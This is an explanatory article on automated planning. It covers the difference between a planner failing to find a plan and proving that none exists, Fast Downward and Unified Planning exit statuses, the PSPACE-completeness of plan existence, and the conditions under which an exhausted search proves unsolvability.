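# "No plan was found" and "no plan exists" in automated planning

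## What are the possible meanings of a planner's failure?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with working out which actions, in which order, lead from a given situation to a goal. A program that does this is called a planner. It takes as input a planning task, which is a formal description of the situation, the available actions and the goal. If it succeeds, it outputs a plan, which is a list of actions to carry out. Typical applications are robotics and logistics.

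A plan is easy to check, because anyone can follow it step by step. When a planner returns no plan, the result is harder to interpret. The planner may have proved that no plan exists, or it may have run out of time, searched only some of the possibilities, or crashed, and planning software has often reported several of these in the same words. *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2020) gives an example in which confusing them could cost money. An internet provider wants to build antenna towers for 5G, and the supplier insists on a minimum number, citing a tool that outputs "unsolvable" for anything less. The provider has to pay for that many towers if the tool has proved this, but may be buying towers it doesn't need if the tool stopped without a proof.

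### Planning tasks, plans and search

Suppose a building has three rooms in a row, A, B and C. A robot and a parcel start in A, and the parcel must end up lying in C. The robot can move to a neighbouring room, pick up the parcel if it lies in the same room, and drop it.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. *Towards Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* (Röger, 2017) treats a state as an assignment of values to a finite set of variables. This example needs only two variables, the robot's room, which has three possible values, and the parcel's place, which has four (A, B, C or the robot's gripper). That gives 3 × 4 = 12 states. The goal is a condition on states. Here it requires the parcel to be in C, so three of the 12 states satisfy it, one for each room the robot may be in.

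*Planning Task Shielding* (2026) has the usual formal definition. A planning task is a tuple $\langle F, A, I, G \rangle$, where $F$ is a set of facts that can be true or false, $A$ is a set of actions, $I \subseteq F$ contains the facts that are true at the start and $G \subseteq F$ those that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, the facts it adds and deletes. Picking up the parcel in A requires "robot in A" and "parcel in A"; it adds "robot holds parcel" and deletes "parcel in A". An action is applicable in a state that contains all its preconditions. Write $\Gamma(I, \pi)$ for the state that results from carrying out the action sequence $\pi$ from $I$, each action being applicable when its turn comes. Then $\pi$ is a plan if $G \subseteq \Gamma(I, \pi)$, and the task is unsolvable if no sequence of any length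 satisfies this. (Usage varies a little. The *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* call any sequence of actions a plan, whether or not it gets anywhere.)

The parcel task has a four-step plan: pick up, move to B, move to C, drop. No shorter plan exists, because the robot has to pick up the parcel, carry it through two doorways and drop it.

Most planners find plans by search. In the general scheme taught in Helmert's *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the planner starts from the initial state, picks a state, generates its successors (the states that a single action leads to) and repeats this until it finds a goal state or has considered every reachable state. With twelve states, the order in which the planner picks them hardly matters. But the number of states generally grows exponentially with the size of the description, which is also one reason it can be very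 hard to decide whether a plan exists. So planners usually steer the search with a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A crude heuristic would be the number of doorways between the parcel and room C.

A heuristic can also return infinity for a state, and the search then discards that state as hopeless. A state really is hopeless, and is called a dead end, if no sequence of actions leads from it to a goal state. The parcel task has no dead ends, since the robot can undo everything it does. A task is unsolvable exactly when its initial state is a dead end.

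### Two failures that look alike

Suppose first that the planner considers only sequences of at most three actions. From the initial state, it reaches two new states with the first action (the robot in B, or the robot in A holding the parcel), two more with the second and two more with the third. Including the initial state, that makes seven states, and the parcel does not lie in C in any of them. In the state closest to the goal, the robot is in C but still holds the parcel. The planner therefore returns no plan, although one exists.

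We now remove the limit and add a safety rule that the parcel must never be in B, whether carried or lying there. In the task description, this rule is an extra precondition that lets the robot enter B only with an empty gripper. The robot can still pick up the parcel in A, but then it can only put it down again. With an empty gripper, it can walk to B and C and back. The planner therefore reaches four states: the robot in A, B or C with the parcel lying in A, and the robot in A holding the parcel. No action leads out of these four states, and none is a goal state. The planner stops and returns no plan, and this time none exists.

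A user who sees only the empty output cannot tell the two runs apart, though the remedy for the first is a higher limit and the remedy for the second is a different rule or building. Knowing how many states were searched would not help either, since the inconclusive run examined seven and the conclusive one examined four.

The logic is simple, but it is worth writing out. Let $A^*$ be the set of all finite action sequences and let $E \subseteq A^*$ be the sequences that a particular search, with its particular limits, examined. If the search returns any plan it comes across, then "this search, with these limits, returned no plan" amounts to

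$$(1)\quad \forall \pi \in E:\ \pi \text{ is not a plan.}$$

"For every action sequence, it is not a plan" is

$$(2)\quad \forall \pi \in A^*:\ \pi \text{ is not a plan.}$$

Claim (2) implies (1), because $E$ is part of $A^*$, but (1) does not imply (2). In the three-step search, $E$ contains only sequences of up to three actions and (1) is true, but the four-step plan makes (2) false. If a planner crashes before it has examined anything, $E$ is empty and (1) is true of every planning task.

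To get from (1) to (2) one needs a further premise:

$$(3)\quad \text{if } A^* \text{ contains a plan, then } E \text{ contains one too.}$$

Under the safety rule this premise holds, even though the search examined only a handful of sequences and $A^*$ is infinite. The initial state is one of the four states, and every applicable action leads from one of the four to one of the four. So every sequence the robot can carry out, however long, ends in a state that the search has already looked at. Röger calls a set of states with this closure property inductive. All the work in a claim of unsolvability goes into premise (3), and a bare "no plan found" gives no hint whether anyone has done it. (Even a proof of (2) is about the task description. A real building might have a back corridor from A to C that the description leaves out.)

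Whether (3) holds depends on the task as well as on the search. If the three-step search runs on the task *with* the safety rule and keeps a list of the states it has seen, it reaches all four states within two actions, finds nothing new with the third, and so never discards anything because of the limit. The same program with the same limit has then proved that no plan exists. Developers of Fast Downward, a widely used open-source planner, took up this case in July 2026, after the planner had begun to report "unsolvable within the bound" for every bounded search that found no plan. simon (2026) pointed out in *report unsolvability for bounded search algos if the bound was not used* that this report is correct but weaker than it needs to be, because a bound that never excludes anything has the same effect as an infinite one.

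### Ways to end without a plan

Unified Planning, a library that gives many planners a common interface, defines a separate status for each of the main cases in *Source code for unified_planning.engines.results*. Fast Downward's *Exit Codes* lists the numbered codes that the planner returns to the operating system when it stops. The two schemes match fairly well.

| How the run ended | Unified Planning status | Fast Downward exit code |
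|---|---|---|
| Proof that no plan exists | UNSOLVABLE_PROVEN | 11 |
| An incomplete search had nothing left to try | UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY | 12 |
| Time limit | TIMEOUT | 21, 23 |
| Memory limit | MEMOUT | 20, 22 |
| Input with features the planner does not support | UNSUPPORTED_PROBLEM | 34, 37 |
| Crash or other internal error | INTERNAL_ERROR | 30, 32, 35 |

Only the first row justifies claim (2). The second is easy to mistake for proof because the search did finish. Its name, UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY, also begins with "unsolvable", although according to the comment next to it in the code, it means that unsolvability is not certain. The library does apply this distinction to tasks that involve timing, where a planner may require a larger minimum gap between actions than the task does. If such a planner returns UNSOLVABLE_PROVEN, the library downgrades the answer to UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY,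 because premise (3) doesn't hold and a plan with smaller gaps might exist.

A reported timeout can mislead because it may apply to only one of a planner's searches. Trappmann (2021), in *Newbe question about searches*, gave Fast Downward ten hours for a sliding-block puzzle and asked why some of its searches reported a timeout. Malte Helmert, one of the planner's developers, explained that this configuration runs many algorithms in turn and gives each a share of the total time, so an algorithm with one per cent of the ten hours gets six minutes. Other searches in the same run ended with exit code 12 and the line "Completely explored state space -- no solution!", although later searches found solutions. Helmert wrote that once the planner has a first plan, it looks only for better ones, and the line means that one particular approach cannot find any.

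These categories took time to emerge. rpgoldman (2012), in *Revise exit status from search*, complained that Fast Downward returned a non-zero exit status both when it exhausted its search space and when it hit an error, so anyone calling the planner from a script had to guess from the printed text which had happened. malte (2012), in *scripts*, warned that planner bugs could easily go unnoticed because the experiment scripts did not distinguish certain crashes from ordinary failures to find a solution. The developers added separate exit codes in 2013.

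Software built on top of a planner can lose the distinction again. L2P, a library for systems in which a language model writes the planning task and a conventional planner solves it, calls Fast Downward and returns a true-or-false value for success and a text. The value is False for a proof of unsolvability, a timeout or a crash, so a program that reads only this value can't tell them apart. up4ros, which connects Unified Planning to robot software, sends the full status as interim feedback, but its final result contains only a success flag and a message.

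### Completeness, termination and sound claims

What a planner's failure to find a plan means depends on three easily confused properties. Given enough time and memory, a complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists, and a terminating planner stops on every unsolvable task. A planner's unsolvability claims are sound if it reports "unsolvable" only when no plan exists. Textbooks define "complete" differently. Helmert calls a search that finds a solution whenever there is one "semi-complete" and reserves "complete" for a search that also terminates when there is none. LaValle (2020), in *Notions of completeness*, requires a complete algorithm to report correctly, in finite time, whether a solution exists. A planner described as complete therefore may or may not be guaranteed to terminate when no plan exists.

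A planner can be complete without terminating. Suppose it tries all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on, without recording the states it has seen. On the original parcel task, it finds the four-step plan. Under the safety rule, it runs forever without returning any answer, because the robot can always walk from A to B and back again, and each extra round trip makes a new sequence to try.

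Conversely, a planner can always stop but be incomplete, meaning that it sometimes fails to find a plan when one exists. Fast Downward includes a version of enforced hill-climbing, a method that searches for any state with a better heuristic value than the current one, commits to it and starts again from there. This version also skips states that it visited in earlier rounds, so it must eventually run out of states. But sometimes the only way to a better state leads through old ones. *EHC can fail to find a solution on undirected state spaces* (dawson-tomasz, 2026) gives a small block-stacking puzzle on which the search fails, although the puzzle has a plan and no dead ends. Helmert confirmed the failure and pointed out that the program prints "Search stopped without finding a solution" and returns exit code 12, so its output does not say that no solution exists.

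Soundness, by contrast, depends on what the planner reports as well as how it searches. A script could run a complete, terminating planner and print "no plan exists" whenever time runs out. Given enough time, the planner would still find a plan if one exists, but the script could report that none exists for a solvable problem.

Fast Downward's wording was unsound in a real case. Logan (2022), in *lazy_greedy([hcea]) fails where lazy_greedy([hff]) and astar(blind()) succeed*, reported a sliding-tile puzzle that two configurations of the planner solved and a third did not. The third used a heuristic that sometimes returns infinity for states that are not dead ends. The search discarded those states and therefore missed the plans that passed through them. Helmert replied that it would be good if the planner could report in such cases that "no solution found" does not imply "no solution exists".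 At the time, searches of this kind still printed the line that had puzzled Trappmann whenever they had no states left to try. In *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness*, a discussion opened by gabi (2026), another developer called the line incorrect for incomplete configurations, because the search may not have explored the whole state space.

The exit codes erred in the other direction, because an exhaustive search that had in effect proved a task unsolvable could end with code 12, which leaves open whether a plan exists. Fast Downward had had a separate code for proven unsolvability since 2013 (now number 11), but the documentation lists only one search that used it. In *Add more information about heuristics and searches to the code*, jendrik (2013) had proposed recording what each search method and heuristic guarantees, and returning the stronger code where those guarantees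 allow it. The developers closed that proposal in 2021 without carrying it out, but they took the idea up again in February 2026 and had merged the change by late July. Fast Downward now checks whether the chosen combination of search method, heuristic and pruning can miss plans, and a new exit code, 13, covers searches that are conclusive only within a cost bound. Iterated search, which runs several searches in turn, still lacks the check. The planner prints a warning in that case and treats the search as incomplete, as simon (2026) shows in *Remove continue_on_fail option in iterated search*.

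## How hard is it to decide whether a plan exists?

A complete, terminating planner settles every planning task eventually, but it can take far longer than anyone can wait. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, usually for the hardest input of each size (the worst case). In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved the basic result that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether a task is unsolvable is PSPACE-complete too.

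### PSPACE and PSPACE-completeness

A decision problem asks a yes-or-no question about every possible input. To compare such problems, theorists use a simple model of a computer, the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into cells with one symbol each, a head that stands on one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, a fixed table of rules uses the internal state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol the machine writes, where the head moves and which internal state comes next. Time is the number of steps, and space is the number of cells the machine uses.

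A problem belongs to the class P if some machine can answer it in a number of steps polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $5n^3$. It belongs to NP if every input with the answer "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence of polynomial length that a machine can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a logical formula of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_5$", each with at most three parts. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true, and any such choice is a certificate.

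PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial number of tape cells, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a machine can try every possible certificate one after another, reusing the same stretch of tape. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, or even larger than P, though theorists usually assume that it is, as Bylander does.

A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B quickly translates every input of A into an input of B with the same answer. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest members of PSPACE, in the sense that all the other members reduce to each of them in this way. A polynomial-time algorithm for plan existence would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE.

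### Bylander's proof

STRIPS, named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, is essentially the formalism of facts and actions introduced above. Bylander also lets preconditions and goals require that a fact be false.

It isn't obvious that polynomial memory is enough. A task with $n$ facts can have $2^n$ states, and a search that records the states it has seen may have to store all of them. Bylander's algorithm stores very little and pays for it in time. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, since one could cut out everything between the two visits, so a solvable task always has a plan of fewer than $2^n$ steps. Write $R(s,t,k)$ for "at most $2^k$ actions lead from state $s$ to state $t$". Then

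$$R(s,t,0) \iff s=t \text{ or a single action leads from } s \text{ to } t,$$

$$R(s,t,k) \iff \text{for some state } m,\ R(s,m,k-1) \text{ and } R(m,t,k-1).$$

The algorithm evaluates $R(I,g,n)$ for each goal state $g$, trying every possible midpoint $m$ at every level. In the parcel task, the four-step plan has the midpoint "robot in B, holding the parcel". Two actions lead to that state, and two more lead from it to the goal.

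The algorithm finishes with one half before it starts on the other, so it can reuse the same memory for both. It stores only one midpoint and a little bookkeeping per level, which takes about $n^2$ bits for $n$ levels and $n$ bits per state. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2017) gives bounds of $O(v^2)$ space and $2^{O(v^2)}$ time for $v$ true-or-false variables. For 20 facts, the midpoints take up 400 bits, but the algorithm may make two calls for each of $2^{20}$ midpoints at each of 20 levels, or $2^{420}$ checks in total. An ordinary search would visit at most about a million states and finish quickly. The midpoint method is far too slow for actual planning, but it proves that deciding whether a plan exists is in PSPACE.

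The other half of the proof translates every problem in PSPACE into planning. *Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) gives a compact version, which starts with any Turing machine that uses only a polynomial number of cells, together with an input. The facts describe the machine's complete situation: "the internal state is $q$", "the head is on cell $i$", and "cell $i$ contains symbol $a$". The initial state describes the machine at the start, with the input on its tape, and the goal is for the machine to be in its accepting state.

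Suppose the rule table contains "in state $q$, on reading 1, write 0, move right and go to state $r$". For cell 3, this rule becomes an action with three preconditions: the internal state is $q$, the head is on cell 3, and cell 3 contains 1. The action deletes these facts and adds three new ones: the internal state is $r$, the head is on cell 4, and cell 3 contains 0. The translation creates one such action for each combination of rule and cell.

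A machine with 10 internal states, 3 symbols and 1,000 cells translates into a planning task with about 4,000 facts and at most 30,000 actions. The size of the task doesn't depend on how many steps the machine runs, even though that number may be astronomical. In each reachable state, the only applicable action, if any, is the machine's next step, so the task has a plan exactly when the machine accepts. If the machine rejects or loops forever, the task is unsolvable.

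### Which restrictions make the problem easier

Bylander's own translation splits each machine step into three smaller actions, which read the symbol, rewrite the cell and move the head. None has more than two preconditions or two effects, so limiting actions to that size does not make the problem easier in the worst case. The table shows how much other limits help.

| Limit on every action | Plan existence |
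|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete |
| Two positive preconditions, two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Two preconditions, one effect | PSPACE-complete |
| One precondition, any number of effects | PSPACE-complete |
| One precondition, one effect | Open: NP-hard and in PSPACE |
| Effects only add facts | NP-complete |
| One precondition, one effect that adds a fact | NP-complete |
| Only positive preconditions, one effect | Polynomial time |
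| One precondition, and a fixed number of goals | Polynomial time |
| No preconditions | Polynomial time |

The difficulty depends heavily on whether actions can delete facts. If actions can only add facts, every useful action adds at least one, so a shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts, and the plan itself is a short certificate. The problem is still NP-complete, because adding a fact can violate another action's negative precondition. Bylander uses this to encode 3-SAT. The planner can mark each variable "true" or "false", but not both, and can mark a clause as satisfied once one of those values satisfies it. It can mark every clause as satisfied exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

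If preconditions and goals are positive as well, no action can block another. A planner can then apply every applicable action until no new facts become true. If a goal fact is still missing, the task is unsolvable, and the planner has proved it in polynomial time. The class with positive preconditions and one effect per action is also easy, because one can reorder any plan to put all additions before all deletions. Bylander fits a slightly modified block-stacking puzzle into this class, since one can always unstack everything before building the towers.

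More expressive task descriptions make the problem harder. Helmert and Röger note that actions written with parameters usually raise the complexity by one exponential level, and that numerical variables make most versions of planning undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly on every task.

The open case in the table is planning with one precondition and one effect per action. Bylander suspected that any fixed number of preconditions would make planning with one effect easier than PSPACE. Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw refuted this in 2014 for two preconditions, which left only the case of one open. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) study how long a shortest plan can be in this case, because the problem is in NP if every solvable task has a plan of polynomial length.

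Using a SAT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas are satisfiable, they proved that the maximum length of a shortest plan is 29 actions for five variables and 39 for six. A plan that passed through every state would have 31 actions for five variables and 63 for six. The proof for six variables took about two weeks on one processor core. For seven variables, they found a problem whose shortest plan has 50 actions but could not show that this is the maximum.

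Shortest plans seem to grow slowly in these results, but the tasks are tiny. Edelkamp and colleagues prove a general bound for tasks with 16 or more variables, under a mild condition on the actions. It shows only that a shortest plan never visits at least a quarter of the states, so the plan could still be exponentially long. They also gave the problem to DeepSeek, a language model, which produced an argument for a bound of $O(n^3)$ steps. The argument relied on a false claim, to which one of their four-variable examples was already a counterexample. Even finding exponentially long shortest plans would not settle the question, because solvable tasks might have short certificates of some other kind.

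### What this means for the answer "no plan exists"

In the worst case, establishing that no plan exists is as hard as establishing that one does. The midpoint algorithm is deterministic and always stops, so swapping its two answers gives an algorithm for unsolvability that needs no more memory. The same swap works for every problem in PSPACE, which means that PSPACE is closed under complement. Unsolvability is also PSPACE-hard, because any PSPACE problem can be reduced to it by reducing the problem's complement, which is also in PSPACE, to plan existence.

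The swap does not work for every kind of algorithm. Helmert and Röger prove membership in PSPACE with a procedure that repeatedly guesses an action and applies it, storing only the current state and the remaining cost budget. By convention, such a procedure answers "yes" if at least one series of guesses succeeds. One failed series does not show that no plan exists, so swapping the outcomes would give "unsolvable" for many solvable tasks. Helmert and Röger therefore rely on Savitch's theorem, whose proof uses the midpoint idea to eliminate the guessing.

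PSPACE-completeness also implies that, unless NP = PSPACE, some unsolvable tasks have no certificate of unsolvability that is polynomial in length and can be checked in polynomial time. If every unsolvable task had such a certificate, unsolvability would be in NP. Since every problem in PSPACE reduces to unsolvability, all of PSPACE would then be in NP, and the two classes would be equal.

Many individual tasks do have a short certificate that no plan exists. For the parcel task with the safety rule, the certificate can be the inductive set of four states, which can be described in one sentence: the parcel lies in A, or the robot is in A and holding the parcel.

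One might expect solvable tasks to be better off, with the plan as the certificate. But plans can be exponentially long, as a binary counter shows. Bäckström and Jonsson describe one with $n$ bits $x_1,\dots,x_n$, all 0 at the start, where $x_1$ is the lowest bit. Action $a_i$ is applicable if $x_i$ is 0 and all lower bits are 1, and it sets $x_i$ to 1 and the lower bits to 0. Let the goal be that every bit is 1. With three bits, written $x_3x_2x_1$, the only plan is

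$$000 \xrightarrow{a_1} 001 \xrightarrow{a_2} 010 \xrightarrow{a_1} 011 \xrightarrow{a_3} 100 \xrightarrow{a_1} 101 \xrightarrow{a_2} 110 \xrightarrow{a_1} 111.$$

In each state before the goal, the only applicable action is the one for the lowest bit that is still 0, so the counter has to pass through all $2^n$ states, which takes $2^n-1$ steps. With 60 bits, the task has only 60 actions, but its plan has about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ steps, and a machine that carried out a billion of them per second would need over 36 years. A long plan does not by itself make the decision hard, because anyone who recognises the counter can see immediately that a plan exists. A variant that counts in Gray code, where successive numbers differ in one bit, has equally long plans although each action changes only one variable.

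The counter can also test whether a logical formula is satisfiable. In a construction by Aghighi and colleagues that Bäckström and Jonsson use, the first $n$ bits stand for the formula's variables, and the counter can advance only if their current values make some clause false. The goal is to get past all $2^n$ combinations, so the task has a plan exactly when no combination satisfies the formula. Take the clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$", with $x_1$ as the right-hand bit. At 00 the first clause is false, so the counter moves to 01. There the second clause is false, so it moves to 10, where both clauses are true and it can't advance. If we add the clause "not $x_2$", the counter can also get past 10 and 11, and it reaches the goal.

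In practice, hardly anyone wants a plan with $10^{18}$ steps. If only plans up to some polynomial length count, say $n^2$ steps, the two answers do differ. A plan is then a short certificate, so existence is in NP. Non-existence is in coNP, the class of problems whose opposites are in NP. No known kind of short certificate works for every claim that all sequences of up to $n^2$ actions fail, and if one existed, NP and coNP would be equal. A user can therefore easily check a plan, but may need an enormous proof to check that none exists.

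This difference depends on the polynomial limit. Bylander shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete again if the input includes an arbitrary number $k$ and the question is whether a plan with at most $k$ steps exists. A $k$ of only 20 digits allows plans far too long to write out.

### Running times and the refuted hypothesis

Knowing that planning is PSPACE-complete isn't enough to predict how long a particular task will take. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that many planners work well in a wide range of domains despite Bylander's theorem. PSPACE-completeness also doesn't imply that planning takes longer than solving an NP-complete problem. Bäckström and Jonsson quote the computer scientist Richard Stearns, who saw no reason to believe that PSPACE-complete problems need more time than NP-complete ones.

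Bäckström and Jonsson therefore looked for explicit time bounds. Their upper bounds come from algorithms that find a cost-optimal plan in at most about $4^v$ steps, where $v$ is the number of true-or-false variables, or about $2^v$ if the number of actions is polynomial in $v$. Their lower bounds rely on unproved assumptions, mainly the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{o(n)}$, that is, with an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. A stronger version, SETH, implies that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves satisfiability in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ for formulas whose clauses have up to $k$ parts.

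In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes ETH. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, for every fixed $k$ the algorithms take time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to make both ETH and SETH false. The planning bounds fared as follows.

| Lower bound on planning time | Assumption | Since October 2026 |
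|---|---|---|
| No $2^{o(v)}$ algorithm for nearly all the NP-hard classes studied | ETH | Lost its support; a slightly weaker bound remains plausible |
| No $2^{(1-\varepsilon)v}$ algorithm for plan existence with one effect per action | SETH | Lost its support, but also follows from a hypothesis that is still open |
| No $2^{o(v)}$ algorithm for bounded-length plans without preconditions, with up to $k$ added facts per action | $k$-Set Cover has no $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm | Lost its support |
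| No algorithm faster than $2^{v/2}$ for bounded-length plans with at most one positive precondition per action | Graph colouring needs time $2^n$ | Does not depend on ETH or SETH |

The bounds in the top row use translations from 3-SAT. One of them turns a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a planning task with $2n+m$ variables, so a subexponential planner would give a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, which is no longer a contradiction. Brunner and colleagues propose to rely instead on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990. They show that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any constant $\varepsilon>0$, which the new algorithms do not contradict. They also prove that lower bounds carry over through translations of this kind. For planning, this rules out time $2^{v^{1-\varepsilon}}$ instead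 of $2^{o(v)}$. An earlier bound by Aghighi and colleagues, which excludes time $2^{v^c}$ for every $c<1$, already had this weaker form, so only its assumption has to change.

The SETH-based bound comes from the formula-checking counter, which needs only $n+1$ variables for a formula with $n$ variables. A planner that took time $2^{0.9v}$ would therefore decide satisfiability in roughly $2^{0.9n}$. The new algorithms are faster than that when the clause length is fixed, but the counter works for clauses of any length. Brunner and colleagues note that the corresponding hypothesis for unlimited clause length is still open. Assuming that hypothesis instead of SETH gives the same planning bound.

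For tasks without preconditions, Bäckström and Jonsson relied on $k$-Set Cover, the problem of covering $n$ elements with as few of the available sets as possible, where each set has at most $k$ elements. They cite a conjecture that this takes exponential time unless SETH is false, and SETH has turned out to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists $k$-Set Cover among the problems that become subexponential. If it is subexponential in the number of elements, the planning bound is also false, because choosing actions without preconditions to add all the goal facts is the same problem.

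In the other cases, losing a lower bound does not produce a faster planner. The translations turn 3-SAT into planning, but using the new algorithms requires translating planning into 3-SAT without making the formula much larger. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) explains that a faster 3-SAT algorithm carries over if the translation increases the formula's size only linearly. *Monotone Local Search* finds that the advantage disappears with $n \log n$ variables. An encoding that gives each of $v$ actions a position in the plan easily reaches that size, since each position takes about $\log v$ bits.

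Savings are harder to get when plans are exponentially long. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends the savings to any procedure that guesses, but the exponent it reduces is based on the number of steps the procedure takes. Guessing a plan one action at a time can take nearly $2^v$ steps, so removing the guesses this way would take far longer than searching all $2^v$ states directly.

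Bylander's theorem does not depend on ETH, because both halves of its proof are explicit constructions that remain valid however fast 3-SAT can be solved. The conclusion that planning has no polynomial-time algorithm does assume P ≠ PSPACE, but the new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute that assumption, since they are still very far from polynomial. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type offer no speedup on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, so they won't speed up planners that use SAT solvers.

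## When may a state-space search that has stopped say that no plan exists?

Planning is hard in the worst case, but many tasks have few enough reachable states for a search to finish. The search keeps a queue of states whose successors it has not yet generated. If it finds no goal state, it stops when the queue is empty. Whether the empty queue proves that no plan exists depends on what the search discarded.

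### The conditions and the proof

An empty queue proves that no plan exists if the search meets these conditions:

- It starts with the initial state in the queue and checks whether each state it expands is a goal state.
- When it expands a state, it tries every applicable action.
- It discards a state only if the state is a dead end or is identical to one that has already been in the queue. In particular, it never discards a state because of a limit on cost, depth or memory.

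Suppose such a search has stopped with an empty queue and found no goal state, although a plan exists. The plan passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, where $s_0$ is the initial state and $s_n$ is a goal state. The search cannot have expanded all of them, because it would have found $s_n$. Let $s_i$ be the first one it did not expand. This state is not a dead end, since the rest of the plan leads from it to the goal. It was also in the queue at some point. If $i = 0$, it was there from the start. Otherwise the search expanded $s_{i-1}$ and so generated $s_i$, which either joined the queue then or had already been in it. But the queue is now empty, and the search removes a state that is not a dead end only by expanding it. This is a contradiction, so no plan exists.

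The proof does not depend on the order in which the search expands states. A heuristic that estimates distances badly therefore wastes time but cannot make the answer false, unless it returns infinity for a state that is not a dead end.

The second condition is stricter than necessary. A search can ignore some actions as long as, in every state from which the goal is reachable, it keeps at least one action that begins a shortest plan from there. If the goal is $d$ steps away, the kept action leads to a state $d-1$ steps away, and so on down to the goal. In the parcel task, for example, a planner can safely ignore the actions that drop the parcel in A or B, because no shortest plan uses them. Pruning methods that are safe separately can be unsafe together. If two equally short routes lead to the goal, one method may remove the first route because the second remains, while the other removes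 the second because the first remains.

*Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* describes a competition planner that prunes safely. It first spends up to 15 minutes collecting partial states (combinations of a few facts) from which it can prove that the goal is unreachable. It then runs a plain breadth-first search and discards every state that contains one of these combinations. If the initial state contains one, the planner can report that the task is unsolvable without searching.

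### Searches that discard too much

Enforced hill-climbing commits to the first state it finds with a better heuristic value and clears its queue each time it does so. An empty queue therefore shows only that the search since the last commitment is exhausted. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001), which introduced the method, proves that the method always finds a plan if the task has no dead ends. A full breadth-first search from the current state would find a goal state if one were reachable, and a goal state always has a better heuristic value, so the search can fail only at a dead end. If that dead end is the initial state, the task is unsolvable. Otherwise, a plan may still exist that an earlier commitment ruled out.

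Checking in advance that a task has no dead ends is also PSPACE-complete. Hoffmann and Nebel show this by adding an action that returns to the initial state from any state. If the original task has a plan, the goal can be reached from every state in the new task by first returning to the initial state. If the original task has no plan, the initial state is a dead end.

*Variants of Enforced Hill Climbing* (Kaynar, 2026) gives an example with six states and reversible moves in which Fast Downward's version fails even though there are no dead ends. The search goes from the initial state (heuristic value 4) to a state X (value 2), and then to a neighbour Y (value 1). The goal is two steps from X in another direction, through a state with value 2. To reach it, the search must go back from Y through X, but X is on the list of visited states, so the search fails. The original version clears that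 list each time it commits to a state, so it goes back through X and finds a plan.

Kaynar also ran both versions on a large set of benchmark tasks. With a permanent list of visited states, 574 runs ended with the exit code for an incomplete search that found no plan, compared with 487 when the list was cleared. The size of this gap is uncertain because other tables in the thesis give between 474 and 482 such runs for what seems to be the same set-up with the permanent list. The clearest evidence comes from Blocksworld (block-stacking puzzles) and Termes, two domains without dead ends. According to Kaynar, every run in these domains that ended this way with the permanent list was on a solvable task.

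The permanent list nevertheless solved more tasks overall (1,279 against 1,037) because it avoids a lot of repeated work. *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions* (2025), however, reports that a new implementation with temporary lists solved more tasks than Fast Downward's in preliminary tests. The new implementation also differed in other ways, so the two results are hard to compare.

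**Helpful actions.** Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF also restricts which actions the search tries. For each state, it finds a plan for a relaxed task in which actions add facts without deleting any. It then keeps only "helpful" actions, those that add a fact the relaxed plan needs at its first step. In Hoffmann and Nebel's small example of how this can go wrong, fact B is true at the start and the goal is to have both A and B. One action adds A but deletes B. Another adds A without deleting anything, but it needs a preparatory action first. The relaxed plan uses the first action because the relaxed task ignores the deletion. The preparatory action is therefore not "helpful", and the search discards it. The search can then only switch between having A without B and having B without A, so it runs out of new states after seeing two, even though the discarded route is a two-step plan.

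Hoffmann and Nebel considered a safer version that would account for all relaxed plans, including longer ones. In all their STRIPS test domains, every applicable action qualified as helpful, so this version pruned nothing.

FF's second rule discards a state if the planner has just achieved a goal there and the relaxed plan would delete it again. This usually stops the planner from stacking blocks in the wrong order. But suppose the goals are A and B, nothing is true at the start, one action adds A, and the other requires A, adds B and deletes A. Any plan must achieve A, delete it to achieve B, and then achieve A again. The rule discards the state after the first action, so the search ends without finding a plan.

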